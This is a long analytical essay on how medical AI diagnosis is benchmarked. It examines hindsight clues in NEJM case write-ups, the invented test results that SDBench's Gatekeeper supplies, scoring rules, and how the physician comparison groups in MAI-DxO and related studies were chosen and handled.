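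The choice of tests also gives clues, but these come from the patient's doctors rather than from the writer. If a record includes a test for a rare infection, someone probably suspected that infection. An AI system giving a second opinion on a real hospital chart would have the same clue, but a system used before any doctor had seen the patient would not.

Even a negative finding can point towards a disease. Suppose a presentation mentions that the patient had no contact with rodents. In a clinic where doctors ask everyone about rodents, that answer makes hantavirus less likely. In a published case, the reader also has to consider why the writer brought up rodents at all:

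odds after reading = odds before × [P(rodents mentioned | hantavirus) ÷ P(rodents mentioned | another illness)] × [P(no contact | hantavirus) ÷ P(no contact | another illness)]

If writers mention rodents in 60% of hantavirus cases and 5% of others, the mention multiplies the odds of hantavirus by 12. If hantavirus patients are half as likely as other patients to report no contact with rodents, that answer halves the odds. A write-up that mentions the patient reported no contact therefore raises the odds sixfold, which takes a 1% probability of hantavirus to nearly 6%. In the clinic, the same answer would have lowered it to about 0.5%.

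These numbers are invented. Writers also have a reason to make the case harder, because a conference isn't much use for teaching if everyone guesses the answer by the second paragraph. Manrai's remark about red herrings suggests that the organisers leave in some misleading findings. Curation could therefore raise or lower a system's score, and we would need an experiment to find out which.

### A passage from Case 18-2025

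Nori and colleagues published the full exchange between MAI-DxO and the Gatekeeper on Case 18-2025, with a label on each reply to show whether it came from the journal's text or the Gatekeeper had made it up. Here is a paraphrase of some of the real findings:

A 63-year-old woman had been short of breath on exertion for two months. She had a dry cough, slept on three pillows and had swollen legs. Over the same period she had a dry mouth, felt very thirsty and passed a lot of urine. She had no fever, night sweats or weight change, and no rash, sensitivity to sunlight, or changes to her hair or nails. Her son had lupus. Scans showed thickened soft tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

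| Finding | What it means medically | What a reader might infer from its inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness, three pillows, swollen legs | Fluid is building up, often because of the heart | Little, since these symptoms brought her to hospital |
| Thirst and heavy urination | Possibly diabetes, or a lack of the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water | The final diagnosis may have to explain these symptoms as well as the breathlessness |
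| No fever, night sweats or weight change | Lymphoma and some infections are less likely | Someone had probably considered lymphoma |
| No rash, sensitivity to sunlight, or hair or nail changes | Lupus is less likely | Someone had probably considered lupus |
| A son with lupus | A slightly higher risk of autoimmune disease | It may be routine family history or a red herring |
| Thickened tissue around the kidneys and aorta | Only a few diseases do this | The diagnosis is probably one of them |

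The thirst is the most useful of these clues. Erdheim-Chester disease, the final diagnosis, can damage the part of the brain that produces the water-retaining hormone, so it can account for both the thirst and the thickened tissue. A hurried doctor might have attributed the thirst to her diuretic tablets and left it out of the notes. But the doctors who saw her may have thought it important long before they knew the diagnosis, in which case the writer only copied it.

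The negative findings are weaker evidence of hindsight, because admission notes usually include a long list of symptoms that the patient denies, and doctors often ask about fever, night sweats and weight loss together. A researcher would need both the original notes and the published text to measure how much the writer's choices helped.

### Two experiments on 377 cases

Buckley and colleagues used 377 cases from CPC-Bench to test how much models depend on different parts of the write-up. In the staged test, they divided each presentation into events, which are continuous stretches of text about the patient at one time and place, such as at home during the three months before admission. Cases had 8.1 events on average, and the model gave a new list of ten diagnoses after each of up to five events.

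| | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list after the first event | 27% | 24% |
| Gain in accuracy by the fifth event | 28 points | 15 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | 20 to 35 points | 9 to 22 points |

The two OpenAI models had similar starting scores, but o3 gained much more from the events that followed. Adding its gain to its starting score gives about 55% after five events, compared with 84% on the full text. The fifth event often comes well before the end of the presentation, so the later events, which probably include many of the hospital's tests, seem to account for much of the remaining gap.

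The extra text mainly helped o3 include the right disease in its list. When the disease was on the list, its average position improved by only 0.30 places between the first event and the last. This average may understate the improvement, though, because diseases that o3 added late may have entered near the bottom.

Even with ten guesses, it is impressive that o3 could list the right disease in over a quarter of cases from the first event alone. Some diseases have a recognisable early course. But the staged test controls only when the model sees each finding, and the person who wrote up those early months already knew how the illness would end. To better isolate the effect of hindsight, a study could give two copies of one model different accounts of the same patients, one using the published first event and the other using the notes doctors made at the time.

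Buckley and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to testing hindsight directly. They deleted findings that the text explicitly described as normal, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. A patient would rarely volunteer these, so a doctor has to look for them. Without them, the models' top-1 accuracy fell by around 2 to 3 percentage points on average, or about 8 to 11 of the 377 cases.

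Normal findings also help doctors rule diseases out, and the deletions removed that benefit along with any hints, so the hints probably raised these models' scores by no more than about 3 points on average. I find this fairly reassuring. In a separate check, the marks given by the language model that graded the answers differed from physicians' marks on 14% of lists. That is far more than 3 points, but the model marked the shortened and complete cases in the same way, so many of its errors should cancel out.

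The write-up may still give a lot away, for two reasons. First, the models may be bad at using normal findings, in which case deleting them could reduce a good doctor's accuracy much more. Second, the experiment kept every abnormal finding, including the ones that a writer who didn't know the diagnosis might have left out. Researchers could test how much the abnormal findings give away by adding irrelevant ones found in real charts, such as old injuries, borderline blood results and harmless cysts, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

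### How the Gatekeeper withholds the clues

SDBench makes the solver request each finding, which should remove most of the help that the selection and order of findings give. Its Gatekeeper runs on o4-mini, follows rules that physicians devised, and works from a file that includes the final diagnosis. It can report a result but not interpret it, and it withholds scans until the solver orders them. It refuses vague requests, so a solver has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". If a finding would prove a particular disease, the Gatekeeper reveals it only when the solver requests that exact test, so a solver who doesn't think to order a biopsy won't learn that the hospital took one.

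The solver still gets some help from the opening summary. The hantavirus patient's summary gives a single laboratory value, the high hematocrit, which is one of the better clues to the disease. Another summary describes a 29-year-old woman whose swollen, bleeding throat hadn't responded to antibiotics, which makes an ordinary infection much less likely. The summary for Case 18-2025 mentions thickened tissue in the chest and abdomen, which the patient's doctors had needed several scans to find, so MAI-DxO started that case with an important part of the investigation already done.

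Nori and colleagues found a subtler problem in their pilot studies. Solvers often asked for information that the published case didn't contain, and the Gatekeeper at first replied that it was not available. Suppose a solver suspects Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body, and orders a copper level. If the reply is "not available", the solver can infer that the patient's doctors may never have measured copper, and that Wilson disease is probably not the answer. These replies also discouraged reasonable lines of investigation.

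They therefore had the Gatekeeper invent results that fit the rest of the case, without telling the solver which were invented. A panel of physicians then checked 508 replies, both real and invented, for mistakes such as hinting at the diagnosis, giving results of tests that nobody had ordered, and offering interpretation. The panel flagged eight replies (1.6%) as potentially problematic and, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

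The rate per case matters more than the rate per reply. The doctors who attempted SDBench made about 14 requests per case. If 1.6% of replies have a problem and the problems occur independently, about one case in five will include at least one problem. Actual leaks should be much rarer. None of the 508 replies contained a leak, so the true rate is probably below about 0.6% per reply, which could still mean a leak in up to 8% of cases.

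### Whether invented results bring the hints back

In the transcript of Case 18-2025, 12 of the Gatekeeper's 21 replies carry the label "synthetic". They include 9 of the 15 answers to questions and 3 of the 6 test results. All three invented test results favoured the correct diagnosis:

- The normal IgG4 level turned MAI-DxO from IgG4-related disease to Erdheim-Chester disease.
- The biopsy showed the cells and protein markers that MAI-DxO was looking for.
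- X-rays of the leg bones showed the symmetrical hardening that MAI-DxO had just described as highly suggestive of the disease.

An invented answer also reported that specialists had confirmed a lack of the water-retaining hormone. However, each reply gets only one label, so a reply marked synthetic may include some facts from the journal. The real record did mention the patient's thirst and heavy urination.

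Nori and colleagues can reasonably reply that the patient did have Erdheim-Chester disease, so real tests would probably have given similar results. The Gatekeeper is supposed to return what a test would have found, and access to the diagnosis helps it do that accurately. Without the diagnosis, it might invent a high IgG4 level and lead a sensible solver to the wrong disease.

But real tests are sometimes wrong or misleading. A fair number of people with IgG4-related disease have a normal blood level of IgG4, and some people without the disease have a high one. Suppose two diseases are equally likely and a test points to the right one 80% of the time. In a hospital, a solver who trusts the test will be right in 80% of cases. If the Gatekeeper, which has the patient's diagnosis, always makes up the textbook result for that disease, the same solver will be right every time. With three independent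 tests of this kind and a majority vote, the hospital figure rises to about 90%, still 10 points below the simulated one.

The panel that reviewed the 508 replies was unlikely to catch this advantage, which comes from many ordinary results all agreeing with the answer. The Gatekeeper gave a normal IgG4 level without comment in reply to a specific order, for example, which broke none of the rules. Someone who checks the replies individually won't notice the pattern.

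MAI-DxO might well have solved Case 18-2025 without the invented results. It also ordered a test for a BRAF mutation, which is common in Erdheim-Chester disease, and the positive result came from the journal. The mutation was in the patient's abnormal cells, so her doctors must have taken a biopsy, and the Gatekeeper may have based its invented biopsy on theirs. The invented IgG4 level probably mattered more, because MAI-DxO requested the biopsy only after seeing it. A falsely high level could have kept MAI-DxO pursuing the wrong disease for longer, or permanently.

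The Gatekeeper may also answer more candidly than a patient would. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO suspected a poison from within the hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the Gatekeeper's reply effectively disclosed that the patient had drunk it. A blood test then confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795. Without MAI-DxO's panel, o3 attributed the illness to the antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's question was excellent, but a real patient might well have denied drinking the sanitizer.

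Researchers could measure the effect of the invented results by changing the information the Gatekeeper has. They could remove the final diagnosis and the decisive test from its file and see how far scores fall. They could also give it a false but plausible diagnosis for the same presentation. If solvers then moved towards the false diagnosis, the invented results must be influencing them. Alternatively, researchers could draw each invented result at random, using the test's published error rates.

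The question still matters for the newer version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026. According to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO*, the benchmark's documentation still allows a plausible synthetic reply when the original case lacks a result. The doctors in the study used the same Gatekeeper, so invented results are unlikely to explain much of MAI-DxO's lead over them. Invented results are a bigger concern for anyone who treats MAI-DxO's score of about 83% as an estimate of how often it would be right with real test results.

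### Why models failed most differentials in another staged test

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) also presented cases in stages, and their results look far worse than those from CPC-Bench. They tested 21 models and report that failure rates on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. 2 Minute Medicine, a news service for doctors, puts the rate above 80% for every model. Final diagnosis had the lowest failure rate of the five areas tested. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, says all the models named the right disease more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information.

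The cases were 29 teaching vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, rather than case records like those in the NEJM. Experts write each vignette to lead a student from the first symptoms through tests to treatment, with questions at every stage. A student must select all the correct options from a list, but the models answered in free text, and medical students matched the models' answers to the options.

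An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. This rule is very strict for a differential, which has several correct options. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all eight right is

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

so it fails 83% of such questions while being right about four options in five. If the question about the final diagnosis has only one correct option, the model has to recognise a single disease, which is much easier.

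Rao and colleagues' other results suggest that the scoring rule explains much of the difference. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and in a regression their accuracy was about 21 points higher on final diagnosis than on differentials. That gap is substantial but much smaller than the failure rates suggest, and the accuracy measure evidently gives credit for partly correct answers.

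CPC-Bench has almost the opposite rule, because it gives full credit if one of ten suggested diseases is right. So o3's 84% on CPC-Bench is compatible with a failure rate above 80% on the MSD vignettes. Both are scores for "differential diagnosis", but a model could get both with the same list.

Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model fails whether it selects too few options or too many. The study also had no doctors for comparison, and Rao and colleagues say they didn't design it to compare models with clinicians. Doctors might also fail most of the differentials under the same rule. The team left optional reasoning settings off to test the basic models, so the results probably understate what some of the models could do.

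The study does support the narrower claim that models do worse at the beginning of a case than at the end, when the text has supplied the examination and test results. This agrees with the staged test on CPC-Bench.

### Cases that a model may have read before

Checks for memorisation, which compare scores on cases from before and after a model's training cutoff, have been mostly reassuring so far. Brodeur and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant drop for o1-preview, and Buckley and colleagues report similar performance on newer cases. Nori and colleagues found that MAI-DxO running on o3 solved 83.9% of the 56 newest cases, slightly more than its 81.9% on all 304. But these checks have to be repeated for every model. The 56 cases date from 2024 and 2025, and the October 2026 study used the same 304 cases to test GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in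 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Training data usually ends some months before a release, so some of the 56 may still have been new to GPT-5. All of them could have been in GPT-5.5's training data, along with the 2025 paper, which includes the answer to Case 18-2025. There is no sign in the scores that GPT-5.5 simply remembered the answers. According to Inc. Russia, it solved 72% of the NEJM cases on its own, fewer than GPT-5's 78.9%, though it reached almost 87% with MAI-DxO. But a lower score can't rule out memorisation of particular cases, and the only clean test is on records published after the training data ends. NEJM publishes about forty a year, so it takes well over a year to collect another 56, and by then developers have usually released a newer model.

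## Which doctors the AI is compared with, and under what rules

Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO outscored doctors on NEJM cases by 66 percentage points in June 2025 and by 47 in October 2026. The system's score changed little, from 85.5% to 83.2%, while the doctors' score rose from 19.9% to 36.1%, mainly because the second study let them look things up. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on which doctors the researchers recruit and what rules they set.

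### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions around an existing language model, which plays five doctors. Nori and colleagues give each of them a job:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the diseases on the list.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite, by pointing out findings that don't fit it and proposing tests that could disprove it.
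- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would answer the same question, and vetoes expensive ones that would probably reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. In Case 18-2025, while the panel still favoured IgG4-related disease, Dr. Challenger objected that bone damage would point to Erdheim-Chester disease instead. The panel ordered a quick, cheap blood test first and X-rays of the leg bones in the next round.

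Nori and colleagues tested five versions of their AI system. Instant Answer diagnoses from the opening summary alone, and Question Only can ask questions but not order tests. The budgeted version receives the estimated cost of its tests and can cancel them, while the unconstrained version ignores cost. The ensemble runs several unconstrained panels separately and has a further panel choose among their diagnoses. With o3 as the underlying model, the unconstrained version solved 81.9% of the cases and the ensemble 85.5%. The ensemble's 66-point lead over doctors therefore comes from comparing several simulated panels with one doctor working alone.

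Most of that lead came from the underlying model rather than the panel. Without the panel, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases, 59 percentage points above the doctors' average. GPT-4o, a much weaker OpenAI model, solved 49.3% without the panel, more than the best doctor in the study. The panel helped weaker models most. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, the panel raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69% in the newer study.

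### The closed-book doctors of 2025

Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the US and Britain, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each typed questions and test orders into a chat window and got replies from the same Gatekeeper that served the AI. They attempted an average of 36 cases each, all from the 56 newest, and gave 764 diagnoses. The best doctor got 41% right. In Microsoft's announcement, King and Nori called them "a group of experienced physicians" and reported that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate.

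Microsoft told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source. They also worked without colleagues or textbooks and could not refer the patient to a specialist, as The Stack pointed out. Nori and colleagues had good reasons to ban searching. The NEJM records are online, so a doctor who searched for a few unusual findings might have found the case and its answer. Some search engines also now add AI-written summaries that could hint at the diagnosis.

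The ban on searching can handicap doctors much more than MAI-DxO, though one can argue that it was fair because neither could search. A language model has absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training, while a doctor learns the common diseases well and learns where to look up the rest. A closed-book test measures how much each can recall, which is reasonable to measure, but doctors don't rely on recall to handle a disease they have never seen.

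The doctors also worked fast, averaging 11.8 minutes per case. In that time they asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests, or one request every 51 seconds, including time to read and think about each reply. Microsoft set no time limit, but it asked them to complete as many cases as possible and didn't tell them whether their answers were right, so they had reason to move on quickly. By contrast, Daniel Restrepo had six weeks to prepare a single case for the Harvard contest.

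Nobody knows how many more cases the doctors would have solved with more time. Nori and colleagues found that diagnoses tended to be more accurate when doctors spent more on tests. This could be because hurried doctors order fewer tests, or because better doctors know which further tests are worth ordering.

The chat window was another handicap for the doctors, though probably a smaller one. They entered one request at a time, while MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests at once. When Nori and colleagues limited MAI-DxO to one request at a time, its accuracy on the 56 cases stayed at 83.9%, so batching wasn't the source of its advantage. That check didn't measure how much typing slowed or tired the doctors, who normally talk to a patient, order a standard set of blood tests together and read the results in a familiar chart.

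The headline scores cover different cases, with the AI tested on all 304 and the doctors on only 56. Using the same 56 for both would have widened the lead of MAI-DxO's unconstrained version, which scored two points higher on them than on the full set.

### How precise the doctors' average is

With 764 diagnoses, the average of 19.9% looks very precise. If each diagnosis were an independent observation, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points either way. But about 14 doctors attempted each case, and when a case is misleading, it misleads most of them. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

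effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number of answers per case, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one case are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different cases) to 1 (all correct or all wrong). If ρ is 0.3, the 764 answers carry about as much information as 159 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 6 points. Differences in skill among the 21 doctors widen the margin further.

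This hardly matters for a lead of more than 60 points, because the margin would be about 10 points even if all the doctors had succeeded or failed together on every case. It would matter a great deal in a comparison with specialists, where the gap might be small. Microsoft could have got a more precise average from the same amount of work by spreading the doctors' answers over more cases. With 764 answers across all 304 cases, two or three per case, the margin at the same ρ would have been about 3.4 points.

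The best doctor's score of 41% is less certain than the average. If that doctor attempted 36 cases, the margin of error is about 16 points, and the highest of 21 scores is probably due partly to luck. If all 21 doctors had a true accuracy of 20%, the top scorer would still be expected to reach about 33% by chance. A score of 41% suggests that the doctors did differ in skill, but the best doctor's true accuracy was probably lower.

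### The open-book doctors of 2026

The later version of the study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, tested 40 doctors both with and without reference material. They solved 22% of the NEJM cases without it, close to the 2025 result, and 36.1% with it. IBTimes UK reports that MAI-DxO solved 83.2%, and UA.News reports that GPT-5 solved 78.9% with only a short prompt. Microsoft estimates that the tests MAI-DxO ordered cost between a third and a half as much as those the doctors ordered.

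Critics of the 2025 rules were therefore partly right. Reference material raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 points, or nearly two-thirds, which is more than three times what the panel added to GPT-5. It also cut Microsoft's headline ratio of AI accuracy to doctors' accuracy from over four to 2.3, although the AI's own score barely changed. But the AI still led by 47 points, so the ban on references explains only a minority of the original gap.

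References may help less than expected because a doctor usually has to suspect a disease before looking it up. For the woman in Case 18-2025, a doctor could have learned which stains to request from a textbook entry on Erdheim-Chester disease. But a doctor who had never heard of the disease would first have had to find it, perhaps by searching for causes of thickened tissue around the kidneys.

An open-book test also brings back the risk that doctors will find the published case. IBTimes UK describes the permitted sources as digital medical reference libraries, which are safer than the open web as long as they don't include NEJM itself. Any doctor who did find a case would have raised the doctors' average and made the AI's lead look too small, so this can't explain why the lead is so large. Restricting doctors to approved libraries makes the lead look too large, because in practice they also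 use search engines, colleagues and increasingly AI.

### When specialists and teams would normally take over

UA.News and Punto Informatico point out that the newer study again left out the specialists and teams who normally handle such cases. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists in 2025 because the NEJM cases span so many fields, but they acknowledge that in practice these doctors might refer the harder cases. They give the example of a complex cancer, where the primary care doctor forms the first hypotheses and sends the patient to an oncologist, who oversees the advanced tests.

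SDBench doesn't allow referrals. A family doctor who recognised that the woman in Case 18-2025 had a serious disease affecting several organs, and promptly sent her to the right clinic, would have done the job well. On SDBench, the same doctor would have had to guess the disease and would probably have failed. The generalists' low scores therefore partly reflect having to finish diagnoses that they would normally leave to specialists.

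Generalists are still the right comparison for places with no specialists, and Nori and colleagues expect the gains to matter most in remote and poorly equipped settings. But SDBench lets a solver order a CT-guided biopsy and a genetic test and see the results at once. A clinic that has no haematologist may not have those tests either. To estimate what MAI-DxO would add there, a tester would have to limit both the AI and the doctors to tests the clinic can get.

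Specialists may do much better in their own fields. *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* put 25 questions about aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, to doctors from three specialties and to AI systems:

| Who answered | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular surgeons | 72 of 75 | 96% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 24 of 25 | 96% |
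| Radiologists | 69 of 75 | 92% |
| System combining several models | 23 of 25 | 92% |
| Emergency specialists | 67 of 75 | 89.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The surgeons may have matched the model because of their expertise in the disease, or because the questions were too easy to reveal a difference. With 25 questions, a single answer changes the model's score by 4 percentage points, and only eight of the questions were about diagnosis. So the result is weak evidence about cases as hard as NEJM's, but it suggests that a model that outperforms generalists may not outperform specialists.

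*ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* tested GPT-4o and 36 neurologists on the same cases, drawn from 100 real patients at two referral centres in Milan. Polyneuropathies are diseases that damage many nerves at once. The researchers wrote up each case in a fixed order and asked the model for a leading diagnosis, two alternatives and one test to confirm the answer. The neurologists saw only diseases from their own field, so the breadth of the test can't explain a low score. This design would suit harder cases, though the study's result applies to only one branch of medicine.

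Testing specialists on the NEJM cases would require someone to match each case to a doctor, and the match could give away part of the answer. A haematologist who receives a case may infer that the patient has a blood disease. It would be fairer to have a generalist who doesn't know the diagnosis read the presentation and decide which specialist to consult. A wrong choice would count against the doctors, as it would in a hospital.

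The doctors' experience matters as well as their specialty. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tests an AI agent called MIRA on hospital records and compares it with two groups of doctors working under the same conditions. One group consists of four fully qualified doctors at a university hospital in Germany, with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other has six doctors, four of them still in training, including one who had just passed the licensing exam. Separate results for the two groups are more informative than one average, which a researcher could raise or lower by recruiting more senior doctors or more trainees.

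A team is harder to simulate. Suppose three doctors each have a 36% chance of solving a case and their successes are independent. The chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.64³ ≈ 74%

This figure is too optimistic for a real team, because doctors tend to fail on the same cases and the team also has to recognise which member is right. Still, it shows how much of a 47-point lead could come from comparing an AI with individual doctors. Microsoft could test this using answers it already has from about 14 doctors on each of the 56 cases from 2025. It could count how often the most common answer was correct, or ask another doctor to choose among the answers, which is roughly what MAI-DxO's ensemble does.

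### The discussants who solved the cases first

The discussants had time to prepare and could use any book. The journal hadn't published the answer yet, so their attempts amount to an open-book test without the risk that worried Microsoft, which was that doctors could look up the answer.

Discussants are a much tougher comparison than generalists. Buckley and colleagues found that discussants were right in 86% of cases in the 2000s and 2010s, while o3's first choice was right in 60% of the cases published since 2015 when it had the full presentation. So o3, which beat generalists by 59 points on SDBench, was apparently 26 points behind the discussants when neither had the decisive test result.

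That gap may overstate the real difference, because the two figures cover different years and a discussant's conclusion can mention more than one disease, while only the top entry on o3's list counts here. o3's top ten included the diagnosis in 84% of cases. MAI-DxO's 83.2% isn't directly comparable with the discussants' 86%, because MAI-DxO could order the decisive test and the discussants could not. In a proper comparison, a current model and the discussant would get the same text and each give one final diagnosis, and the same people would mark both without knowing which was which.

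The discussants had advantages of their own. The hospital may choose an expert whose field suits the case, so the invitation can hint at the diagnosis, just as it would for a haematologist in a study. Discussants also had weeks rather than minutes to work on the case. These advantages are a reason to use discussants when testing a claim that AI outperforms the best doctors, because that claim should hold even when the doctors have every reasonable form of help. The developers of INTERNIST-1 compared their program with discussants as early as 1982.

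Comparing the AI with discussants also gives more precise statistics for less effort. With one discussant for each of 304 cases, an 86% score would have a margin of error of about 4 points, smaller than the realistic margin for the 764 answers that Microsoft collected. Researchers could also count the cases that only the AI or only the discussant solved. If both counts were large, the AI and the discussants would be good at different cases, and a doctor would have reason to consult the AI even if its average were lower.

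### Votes by journal readers

The reader votes on NEJM's case challenges come from far more people than any study could recruit, but nobody knows much about the voters. A voter may be a specialist in the disease, a medical student or someone who clicked at random. Voters can look things up or consult other people, and they choose from a list instead of coming up with the diagnosis themselves.

Across 20 of these cases, the share of readers who voted for the correct diagnosis ranged from 9% to 63%. If there were six options, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so readers did worse than chance on the hardest case, evidently because the case misled them. On the easiest case, about 56% of readers must have known the answer if the rest guessed at random.

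A spread this wide makes it risky to test doctors and an AI on different cases, because a few easy ones can change an average a lot. A researcher who wanted to give doctors fewer cases could use the votes to choose a smaller set that is about as hard as the full one.

The votes are much less useful for ranking an AI against individual doctors than for comparing it with the average reader. The Danish researchers who tested GPT-4 on 38 case challenges in 2023 found that it got 57% right, compared with an average of 36% for readers. They also reported that it beat 99.98% of simulated readers, whose answers they drew from the votes on each case. But the simulation can't include a consistently good reader, because a simulated reader who gets one case right is no more likely to get the next one right. If half the real readers were right 20% of the time and half were right 52% of the time, the average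 would still be 36%, but about one reader in seven would beat GPT-4.

### Which doctors to recruit for each claim

Each claim about AI and doctors needs a different physician arm:

| Claim | Doctors | What they may use | How to run the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI recalls more medicine than a generalist | Family doctors and hospital generalists | Memory only | Same cases and requests for both, with no pressure to hurry |
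| The AI gives a better first opinion than a generalist | The same | Their usual references | Ordinary patients, with credit for a correct referral |
| The AI diagnoses better than a specialist | Specialists, matched to each case by someone who doesn't know the answer | References and the original images | Results reported by specialty and experience |
| The AI diagnoses better than a hospital | A team from a different hospital, with its own radiologist and pathologist | Anything, including one another | Days rather than minutes for each case |
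| The AI is better than the best doctors | Discussants | Whatever they used at the time | Same text for both, without the decisive test |
| The AI helps doctors diagnose | One pool of doctors, split at random | Usual references, plus the AI for one group | Compare the two groups of doctors |

Microsoft's 2025 study fits the first row fairly well, except that it asked its doctors to complete as many cases as possible. The 2026 study comes closer to the second, but without referrals. Neither provides much evidence for the next three. For the last row, the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning by Goh and colleagues, with 50 doctors and vignettes based on real patients. Such a trial can show that an AI outperforms doctors but doesn't help them much, for instance because they ignore its correct suggestions.

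The team in the fourth row has to come from a different hospital because the original hospital supplied the answer key. It also needs cases that its members can't find online, which for NEJM means cases the journal hasn't published yet. If the journal let researchers use a year's cases, about forty, and five doctors or teams attempted each one, the margin of error would be about 10 points at the same ρ. That would be precise enough to confirm a 47-point lead over generalists, but it would take several years of cases to tell whether a model was slightly better or worse than a good hospital team.

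## Whether scores on published cases predict performance on ordinary patients

People who say that a score on NEJM cases predicts performance in practice may mean that the best-scoring system will also be the best in a clinic, that its lead over doctors will be about as large there, or that patients will be healthier if their doctors use it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a system could be the best available for every kind of patient and still be no better than the doctors at a particular clinic, or it could outscore those doctors without improving anyone's health.

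Four studies from 2026 help test these claims. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 models NEJM cases, teaching cases and the records of 76 emergency patients. Microsoft ran MAI-DxO on 325 emergency admissions as well as its 304 NEJM cases. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*) had AMIE interview real patients before their clinic appointments. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*) tested an agent called MIRA on hospital records.

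| System | Patients | Source of the true diagnosis | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 76 people admitted from an emergency department | The main article leaves this to its supplement | The consultation, since models and doctors only read the notes of patients whom others had treated |
| MAI-DxO | 325 people admitted from an emergency department | Hospital charts, some of which clinicians rechecked | The questions, the test orders and any results missing from the chart |
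| AMIE | 98 people at a primary care clinic | Three internists' review of each chart eight weeks later | Nothing in the conversation, but nobody acted on AMIE's treatment plans |
| MIRA | Real patients' hospital records | Presumably the hospital record | The record system and the conversation with the patient |

### From journal cases to 76 emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on the NEJM and teaching cases, and the full o1, released that December, on the emergency patients. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* incorrectly describes the model that read the hospital records as the preview version. The two models are closely related, so comparing the results is still useful, but part of any difference may come from the model rather than the patients.

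On published and teaching cases, o1-preview was usually far ahead of doctors. It beat them on both top-1 and top-10 accuracy in 101 NEJM cases that doctors had attempted for the AMIE study. The table gives its results on three other sets, with GPT-4 and doctors from earlier studies for comparison:

| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 NEJM Healer teaching cases, share of written answers with full marks | 98% | 59% | 35% (senior), 22% (in training) |
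| Five cases about treatment, median score | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Six unpublished diagnostic cases, median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The lead on the six unpublished cases was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few cases. They still deserve some attention because they come from the private 1994 set, which o1-preview is unlikely to have seen in training.

For the emergency test, the team chose patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The models and two senior internal medicine doctors read the text in each patient's record as it stood at three points: at triage, after the emergency doctor's first assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other senior doctors scored the lists on the Bond scale without knowing who or what had written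 them, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. The blinding worked well, since when asked whether a human or an AI had written each list, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of them and the other for 94%.

The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
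| On admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

o1 also did better than GPT-4o overall. At triage it got 9 more patients right than Physician 1 and 13 more than Physician 2, and after the emergency doctor's assessment it was 8 and 15 ahead. By admission it was only two patients ahead of Physician 1, and the two doctors differed from each other by seven. With only two doctors, the comparison can't show how o1 would rank among the senior doctors of even one hospital. A third might well have beaten it on admission.

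The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), included 79 emergency patients, and o1 diagnosed 65.8% of them correctly at triage. The later version dropped three patients, which hardly affected the comparison because o1's score and the doctors' scores both rose slightly.

Rodman told NPR that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The notes were messier than a journal article, and the team didn't rewrite them, but clinicians had already decided what to ask the patient and what to write down. The later notes may also contain the emergency doctor's own suspicions, which would help anyone who read them. If so, the triage result is the best measure of what o1 could add, because the fewest clinicians had recorded an opinion by then.

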